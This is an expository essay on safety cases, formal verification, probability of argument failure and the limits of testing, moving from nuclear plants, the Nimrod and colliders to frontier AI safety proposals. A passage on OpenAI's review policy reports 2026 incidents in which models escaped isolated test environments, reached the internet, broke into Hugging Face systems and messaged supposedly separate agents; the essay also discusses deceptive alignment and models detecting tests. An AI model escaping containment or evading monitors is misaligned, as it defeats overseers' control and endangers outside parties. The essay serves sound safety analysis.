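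A proof and a set of tests are likely to share a flaw if both are based on the same mistaken requirement. If doctors wrongly told the pump company that 8 milligrams an hour was safe for everybody, the proof, the bench tests and the cartridge records could all be faultless, and frail patients could still stop breathing. A proof and a test complement each other better when the test checks something the proof assumes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this when they compared their mathematical model of a processor with a physical circuit board.

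Bloomfield and Rushby want the same variety in the design itself. They think developers don't yet understand how AI works internally well enough to show that it avoids faults, and they call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. They would trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventional enough to verify thoroughly. Auto GCAS guards a human pilot in much the same way. This is harder when the guard has to recognise other cars or pedestrians, because it may need AI itself and may then miss the same things as the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding that guard with a system that is simpler or built differently.

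### From British reactors to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Safety cases suit regulation in which the authorities set a goal and the operator has to show how its own design meets it. Detailed rules can work well for a familiar machine, but nobody can write a rule against an unrecognised hazard. A safety case at least obliges the operator to look for such hazards.

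Other industries adopted the idea, sometimes after a disaster. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms, and regulations in 1992 made them compulsory. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 without recognising how serious this long-standing danger was.

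Haddon-Cave called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, did not do its job properly either.

In 2011 Leveson, by then a leading safety engineer at MIT, argued that the method itself encourages such failures. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm. She also complained that hardly anyone had measured whether safety cases make systems safer.

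Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, System Theoretic Process Analysis, covers the people and organisations around a machine as well as its parts. This matters because parts that all meet their requirements can still cause an accident together, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. They give Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of failures involving such interactions. A safety case that covers a machine one part at a time could easily miss these interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby also report that researchers who applied Leveson's method to an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs found previously unrecognised hazards.

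Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers are biased whether or not they write their reasoning down, and that writing it down lets critics challenge it. Some also want authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. One defeater for the pump would be "someone might put it on a high shelf". This brings Leveson's search for danger into the safety case, and it is the most persuasive of the replies.

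Defenders also blame the Nimrod disaster on bad work rather than on the method. They are partly right, since a competent team would not have left so many hazards unresolved. But a manufacturer, an independent adviser and a military project team had all handled the Nimrod's safety case, so outside review evidently offers little protection when everyone expects the technology to be found safe. Reviewers need enough time and expertise to find a serious flaw, and enough authority to stop the project when they do.

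### Proposals for frontier AI

In 2024 two groups proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider how a developer could argue that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They discuss four kinds of argument:

- The AI is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
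- It might be capable, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- It could cause a catastrophe despite the controls, but it can be trusted not to.
- Other AI systems, which have earned people's trust as advisers, judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models become more capable. The second depends on how well the controls work against an AI that is trying to evade them. The third is even harder to support, partly because some models can recognise when they are being tested. The fourth shifts the problem to the advisers, because someone first has to establish that they are trustworthy.

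*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how safety cases would fit with the safety frameworks AI companies already publish. A framework is a policy for a whole company, while a safety case assesses one system. Developers could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model and to explain how they had followed their framework, including the parts that call for judgement. Regulators could use it to check compliance. Both proposals were influential. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic.

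The method was designed for machines that behave more predictably than AI systems. Lee and colleagues observe that engineers normally build a reactor or an aircraft to a detailed specification and can list many of its hazards in advance. AI developers train a model and then discover what it can do. They often have no agreed right answers to test it against, so their argument may be only that it is no worse than the system it replaces. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without notice, which can invalidate the evidence that the product is safe.

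Lee and colleagues sort the evidence developers can use into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. Formal evidence includes proofs, and operational evidence comes from real use. The classification makes it easier to notice when a safety case relies on only one family. It does not show how much weight an item deserves, and two items from different families may still share a flaw.

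### Arguing for safety after the system is built

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Both proposals from 2024 cite the use of safety cases in other dangerous industries as a reason to adopt them for AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a weak reason unless AI developers also adopt those industries' practices.

Their main complaint is that a typical AI safety case starts when the model is finished. Developers test the model, fail to find anything too dangerous and argue that it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one step.

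A safety case covering an AI model's whole life would record why the developers chose its design and whether they removed material about weapons from the training data. It would list the hazards they knew about, what they did to reduce each one and who accepted the remaining risk. It would also cover monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument for two hazards: that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they include evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

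This is a fair criticism of Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions. It applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. But the comparison with aircraft engines also shows how hard the alternative would be. AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model deceptive than engine designers know about what makes a blade crack. A complete record of the developers' decisions might therefore show that they were careful without showing that their care had worked. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with AI.

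Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should publish reports on the risks of their models instead of safety cases. One reason, similar to Leveson's, is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will start to think like its advocates. Greenblatt also doubts that companies could produce a rigorous safety case for very powerful AI if it arrives within a few years. A risk report would still be useful then, because the company could write that the risk is high.

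Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers who write a safety case properly collect evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies mainly to the version that AI researchers have adopted. This narrows the disagreement but does not remove it. The engineers must still conclude that the system is acceptably safe, and a regulator can refuse approval if they fail to justify that conclusion. This requirement makes a safety case more useful as a condition for release, but it also gives the engineers a stronger motive to conclude that the system is safe, which is what worries Greenblatt.

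### Safety reviews at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star", though it acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal partly addresses the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

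Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a policy that divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese news report on the policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

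OpenAI uses a different mix of safeguards at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it, because it does not think it can count on the model's good behaviour yet. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates users who may be misusing the model. The safeguards are meant to back each other up if one fails.

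Two incidents in 2026 show why the company wanted more than one layer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had found a way to use one internal service, which supplied software components, to reach the internet and to exchange messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet both depended on that service, though they might have looked independent.

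In September another model found a fault in the settings of its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A safety case would have been wrong to rely on isolation, and too optimistic if it relied on people to intervene quickly. OpenAI has since added two independent layers to block such connections and a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. It also has its strongest models keep trying to break out, which tests the isolation more thoroughly than waiting for another escape would.

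OpenAI's policy gives outsiders a smaller role than British nuclear regulators have. According to 日本時事新聞, outside organisations test the most capable models before public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A British nuclear operator must satisfy a regulator that can refuse it permission to run the plant.

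Some people in the AI industry want to give outside auditors similar power, so that a company would have to halt development until it answered their objections. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts this would work. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects dangerous development would continue "with a stamp of approval".

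If no convincing case exists, strict auditors could refuse every dangerous model, so this objection depends on how well they could withstand the pressure. Westover also argues that even perfect judgements about deployment would come too late. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before the company tried to release it. If a company promises to stop only when danger is close, governments may have too little time to reach an international agreement.

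Westover would therefore start slowing AI development now, while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment, for instance by banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research. Inspectors could enforce this ban without judging whether any model was safe. But the ban would hold back a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one, and the dangerous one might be no safer after six months.

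## How far a proof or a risk calculation can be trusted

Proofs, risk estimates and safety cases are all arguments, and any of them may contain a mistake that every reviewer has missed. This possibility is called argument failure. If engineers put the chance of a breakdown at 10 percent, a slight possibility that they have miscalculated barely changes the figure. Argument failure matters far more when they report that a disaster is almost impossible, because a mistake in their reasoning may be much more likely than the disaster.

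### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. What people need to know is

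$$P(X) = (1-f)\,P(X \mid A) + f\,P(X \mid \neg A),$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is unsound and $f$ is the probability that it is.

Suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose too that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The formula gives

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

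or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A second argument would help much more. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both rest on the same false assumption, the total risk is about one in ten million. Shared flaws limited the checks on the painkiller pump in the same way.

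A formal proof is an extreme case of this, where $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, is zero. The remaining risk is the chance that the specification, the model or the proof checker is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if one of them is.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model gave an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. But reviewers may read a report about the end of the world more carefully than an ordinary paper. The figures make 1 in 1,000 a reasonable guess at the failure rate for safety reports, but they are not a direct measurement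 of it.

Nearly any correction to a risk estimate of one in a billion will raise it, because the estimate leaves almost no room for the true figure to be lower. Ord and colleagues accept that, for estimates in general, extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it.

Another objection is that nobody can be certain that any argument is free of flaws, so the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. One reply is that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but for a new technology someone has to judge which ways of causing a disaster are plausible, and experts may disagree.

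The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should accept the report's figure as stated. The estimate then becomes $0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

Very small probabilities can be trustworthy. Lottery operators rely on them every week, but they have a simple model and a long record of draws to check it against.

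### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take the theory of gravity from Newton, build a model from the positions and speeds of the asteroid and nearby planets, and then calculate the asteroid's path. If $T$ means that the theory is adequate, $M$ that the model is adequate and $C$ that the calculations are correct, then

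$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

If the three parts of an argument have probabilities of 99.9, 99 and 99.9 percent of being right, the whole argument has a 98.8 percent chance of being sound. The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's physics is adequate for most asteroids, although Einstein's is more accurate.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.

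The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, were expert physicists who knew that lives were at stake. Their theory was adequate, but their model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the explosion's energy. They expected the equivalent of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

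Errors in calculation are common too. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. About 1 to 2 percent of the drug doses that hospital staff give are wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, but not thousands of times more careful, and suggest that they make about 1 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

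A proof checker can reduce $P(\neg C)$, the probability that the calculation is wrong, to almost nothing, and careful engineers can prove that a model follows from a theory. But neither kind of proof can show that the theory itself is complete, so neither would have revealed that Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth left out radioactivity.

### The collider safety case

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

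Physicists' basic reply was that cosmic rays already hit the Moon with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. But the debris from a cosmic ray impact flies off at great speed, whereas the head-on collisions in a machine could leave behind a slow strangelet, which would have more time to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 paper about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Stars would eventually absorb any strangelets that these collisions made and would explode if the strangelets were dangerous. The paper used the number of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

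The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk reported in the paper.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because anyone who can look at the evidence must live on a planet that survived. After correcting for this effect, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, but the correction depended on a complicated model of how planets form.

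The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered a sequence of arguments about whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up near Geneva in 2008, could endanger the Earth. According to accepted theory, any such black hole would evaporate at once. One that did not would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have trapped them long ago. If black holes could somehow be both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed old stars astronomers can still see.

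Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails, but they don't think the safety report should settle the question. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC, the risk of disaster must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they see no substantive argument for a figure that low.

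This is the weakest part of their case, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Readers who think 0.15 percent is far too high for an event that no well-supported theory predicts would have to defend their own figure. The LHC's years of operation are weaker evidence for a lower figure than they might seem, since nobody would be around to record a disaster.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2017), traces how the argument about black holes kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate. In 2004 a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned the work that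 led to Giddings and Mangano's paper.

Within a decade, one safety argument about black holes had turned out to be wrong, and another had become too doubtful to stand alone. That is a poor record for arguments whose chance of serious error Ord and colleagues generously put at 1 in 10,000, but the sample is tiny, and none of these failures revealed a real danger.

Johnson also doubts that the reviewers were independent. All five members of the LHC's safety group were CERN physicists, including Mangano, and Giddings had already arranged to visit CERN. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Outsiders were hard to find because about half of the world's particle physicists use CERN. Johnson suggests that judges who cannot check the physics should ask who made the argument, what they stood to lose and how many debatable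 steps it contains. The answers could give judges reason to distrust a risk estimate without providing a better one.

Internal review had already failed at the LHC on a much easier problem. In 2007 one of its magnets broke apart in a test because the designers and four engineering reviews had missed a simple imbalance of forces. Ord and colleagues recommend that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

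### Where verified systems fail

Nobody can count how often arguments about the end of the world fail. But researchers can look for bugs in verified software and check whether the error was in the proof or in one of its assumptions.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including some compilers that engineers use for safety-critical systems.

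Comparing outputs would fail if several compilers made the same mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found many shared failures among separately written programs, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They think this is because compilers' internal designs differ greatly.

One of the 11 was CompCert, the compiler that its developers had mostly proved correct. Six of its bugs were in the unverified part that first reads the program. In one case, CompCert treated −1 as larger than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number over that limit, and the proof did not rule this out. An unverified tool that ran later caught the error.

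In every other compiler it tested, Csmith found bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges the program to make it faster. CompCert's middle stage was verified, and Csmith found none there in about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that the proof worked. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs found elsewhere in CompCert by extending the proof to more of the compiler.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three formally verified research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on the same data even when some crash or messages are lost. The rules for reaching agreement, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program. After more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the team found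 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Where the bugs were | CompCert (wrong translations only) | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code around the verified part | 6 | 11 |
| Specifications, including the description of the processor | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | None reported | 3 |
| Verified part | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs around the distributed systems came from false assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's developers assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece, so a partial one crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

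One of the 11 might belong in the bottom row of the table. A function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed when a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues attributed the crash to the code's surroundings because the proof did not cover memory use, but that distinction may not matter to a user whose server has crashed.

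The specification bugs did no immediate harm, but they would have let faulty programs pass verification. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines of the program so that it could carry out a request twice, and it still passed. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, although it probably would be one for a bank that relied on the system for payments.

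A bug in IronFleet's tools was more alarming. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool that called it could report success, even for a program that asserted something false. The crash was easy to trigger because the developers had packaged the proof-searching program with incompatible files.

All four verified systems had bugs, so calling a whole product "verified" is weak evidence that it has none. But the proofs greatly narrowed down where to look for bugs. Those in the distributed systems were mostly in a few hundred lines where verified code interacted with everything else, and the researchers' tests of those lines detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

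Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems that had not been formally verified. Only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, while 390 were in data storage and management tools. Even a perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented only about 2 percent of the reported bugs, though perhaps some of the worst ones. To prevent most of the bugs, developers would have to verify those tools too.

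### The dispute over program proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail. They said mathematicians don't trust a theorem merely because someone has written down a proof. One proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before anyone found the fatal flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a proof more as they explain it to each other, simplify it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. They expected that nobody would do this with a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program, so people would have to take it on blind faith.

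They also argued that no proof can cover the step of translating what people want into a formal specification. Real specifications are long and odd. The French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications also change constantly, and one altered line might invalidate the whole proof. They concluded that a verifying program would never approve any real system.

Many of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979) were enthusiastic about the paper they discussed. One user of statistical software preferred a program with two bugs now to a perfect one next year. Another letter writer predicted that a formal specification would be about as long as the program and as likely to contain mistakes.

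The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct. Testing a program on a few cases is like checking a claim about triangles by drawing some, which was the only way to check one before Euclid. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport granted that the paper he was answering made excellent observations, but complained that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

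A longer letter answered the paper point by point. The writer argued that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce, and could come to trust a proof checker in the same way. Developers could also verify a large program one part at a time and keep most of the proof when they changed a part. The writer accepted that no proof can show what users want, so a verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't rule that out.

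De Millo and colleagues were wrong about what was possible. CompCert, seL4 and xv6 are real systems with machine-checked proofs, and AI agents now repair such proofs within hours of a change. A blog by Lipton, one of De Millo's co-authors, relayed CompCert's good results in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

Their point about specifications has held up much better. The definitions behind the main xv6 theorem are about two-thirds as long as the kernel. For a time, the researchers had a valid proof of the wrong theorem about saved files.

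De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the protections that would have limited the damage. The creators of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected none. Verdi's crashes fit this pattern to some extent, since its developers assumed that requests would arrive whole and its server could not handle one that didn't.

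In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that claims about what a physical computer will do need evidence from observation, however good the proof. A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, which obeys its rules by definition, but physical chips can overheat, wear out or have manufacturing faults.

Defenders of verification replied that they had never claimed certainty about hardware, and that every branch of engineering faces the same gap between mathematics and the world. The long 1979 letter had already compared program proofs to bridge calculations, which are imperfect but useful. It blamed the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on designers who had not tried to prove that it would stand. But the designers had calculated the loads using a model that left out how wind could twist the deck, so the example supports Fetzer at least as well as it supports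 his critics.

Both sides could accept a proof that starts from a written description of the chip, together with tests of whether real chips match the description. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for xv6. They could not test every chip in every condition, so Fetzer's point still applies, but only to a short list of assumptions rather than to the whole program.

### Guarantees for AI in the physical world

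The gap is much wider for an AI system that acts on people, animals or the weather, because nobody can describe those nearly as well as a chip designer can describe a chip. In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips that run AI should be built to operate only with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI the following year. Sceptics doubt that such guarantees can cover the most worrying threats any time soon.

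No drone or DNA machine in use comes with a proof that it cannot cause harm, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Engineers did use formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification covered the logic of the design, but not the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about four-fifths of that risk.

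Proving that a new DNA sequence could not harm anyone would be harder still, because researchers would have to simulate its effects on the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation of a very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may do its damage over years. Researchers would also need data about the body's starting state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

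Even with a perfect model, customers would have to know that the machine they were using matched the one in the proof. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot check what is running. Sceptics conclude that guarantees would require continual inspections of hardware and code, which AI companies might resist and which could create security problems.

Defenders reply that most useful guarantees don't require simulating the human body. A DNA synthesizer could be designed not to make anything that resembles a listed pathogen, and proving that it never does requires a model of the machine and a definition of "resembles". Hardware could erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it, which would make a swapped or altered machine easier to detect. Where a model is uncertain, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

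Screening against a list of known pathogens works well for known dangers, but it cannot stop an AI that designs a new pathogen. If the machine instead refused every sequence that experts had not approved, it would be useless for much research. A developer can often get a proof by narrowing the claim or restricting the system, but the proof may then cover too few dangers, or the system may do too little to be useful.

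Sceptics also doubted that AI would help much before it surpassed human experts. They expected it to get better at proofs, and in 2026 it improved greatly. But they had always thought the main difficulty lay in the models and the data, and skill at proving theorems does not provide the missing facts about cells.

### Why learned systems get statistical guarantees

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* why engineers cannot verify a neural network as they would ordinary software. Developers train a network on examples because nobody can write down exactly what it should do. For instance, no one has a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness.

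Researchers therefore usually verify a more limited property called local robustness. If a network correctly classifies a picture $x$ as a stop sign, they try to prove that it gives the same answer for every picture that differs from $x$ by at most a small amount in each pixel. Such a proof rules out some attacks on that picture, but it does not show that the network recognises stop signs in general, or that it would recognise the same sign in snow.

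Size also limits what can be proved about a neural network. Earlier methods that gave definite answers worked only on small networks, and those that accepted looser bounds reached about 10,000 artificial neurons, when networks in practical use had millions. In yearly competitions, verification tools have since handled networks with millions of adjustable numbers. But the competition problems still mostly concern small changes to particular inputs, and solving them is far from proving that a general-purpose AI behaves well.

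Bensalem and colleagues propose aiming for a statistical guarantee:

$$P(\text{error rate} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 and $\delta$ at 5 percent, this means more than 95 percent confidence that the network errs on at most 1 in 10,000 inputs. The 3/n rule gives the same kind of result.

Bensalem and colleagues would also have a separate monitor check every input. The monitor groups past inputs by similarity and records whether the network handled each group well or badly. It accepts new inputs that fall into a group the network handled well and rejects those that fall into a group it handled badly. A monitor that rejected every input would be safe but useless, so developers have to balance safety against usefulness. Bensalem and colleagues did not combine the monitor's separate error bounds into one guarantee for the network, leaving that to future work.

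A guarantee of this kind is more like a test result than like the proof about seL4. The mathematics is rigorous, but the guarantee, like a test, depends on data that represent the conditions of use. If a driverless car moves from California to Norway, we can't use a theorem about the California data to work out how much its error rate has changed.

### What a fair comparison would need

The studies of verified software counted bugs but did not measure failure rates, and one bug that is triggered every day can do more damage than ten that are never triggered. Fonseca and colleagues also chose not to compare bug counts for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones had far more features, users and developers.

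Jones (2017), a critic of the claims made for formal methods, described the missing comparison in a mailing-list message about the paper *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. It would test which technique produces the most reliable software given the same resources. Verified systems may have fewer bugs partly because exceptional programmers spend years on small programs. The same people might also have done very well with the same budget for testing.

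An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give 20 teams the same informal requirements and the same budget, randomly assign ten to verify their software and ten to test it, then run every version under realistic conditions, with lost messages and broken disks, and count the dangerous failures. The teams would have to write their own specifications, since that is where proofs often go wrong. Hardly anyone could have paid for such an experiment when a proof like seL4's took 20 person-years, but it is much more practical now that AI agents can write most of a proof.

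If the tested versions failed once in 10,000 hours and the verified ones once in 100,000, running each group for a million hours would produce about 100 failures in the tested group and 10 in the verified group, a clear difference. But if both groups failed less than once in ten million hours, the same experiment would probably produce no failures.

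## Whether testing can show that a disaster is extremely rare

Counting failures is a good way to compare two systems as long as both fail during testing. Regulators require ultra-high reliability from the systems that keep an airliner in the air, meaning fewer than about one failure per ten million hours. At that rate, even a long and expensive test will usually record no failures.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a conclusive test would take. The two NASA researchers considered a flight-control computer that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour. On average, such a computer would fail once every

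$$\frac{10\ \text{hours}}{10^{-9}} = 10^{10}\ \text{hours}.$$

| Computers on test at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers could rarely afford more than ten such computers, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. They would need three times as many hours, all without a failure, to claim with 95 percent confidence that they had met the target, according to the 3/n rule.

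Processors are much cheaper now, and a million of them could run the software for 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But the flights would have to be simulated, and they would have to include the conditions that arise once in 10 billion hours. Nobody has seen most of these conditions, so the simulator will include them only if its designers thought of them.

The sociologist Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, argues that testers can never be sure they have thought of everything, because they can control only a limited number of conditions and an unlimited number might matter. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, engineers built flood defences for the largest tsunami they believed possible. Regulators assessed those defences with models that assumed the same maximum earthquake, so the assessment could not expose the mistake. Some critics say seismologists had recognised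 the danger before the 2011 tsunami, but more runs of the same models would not have revealed it.

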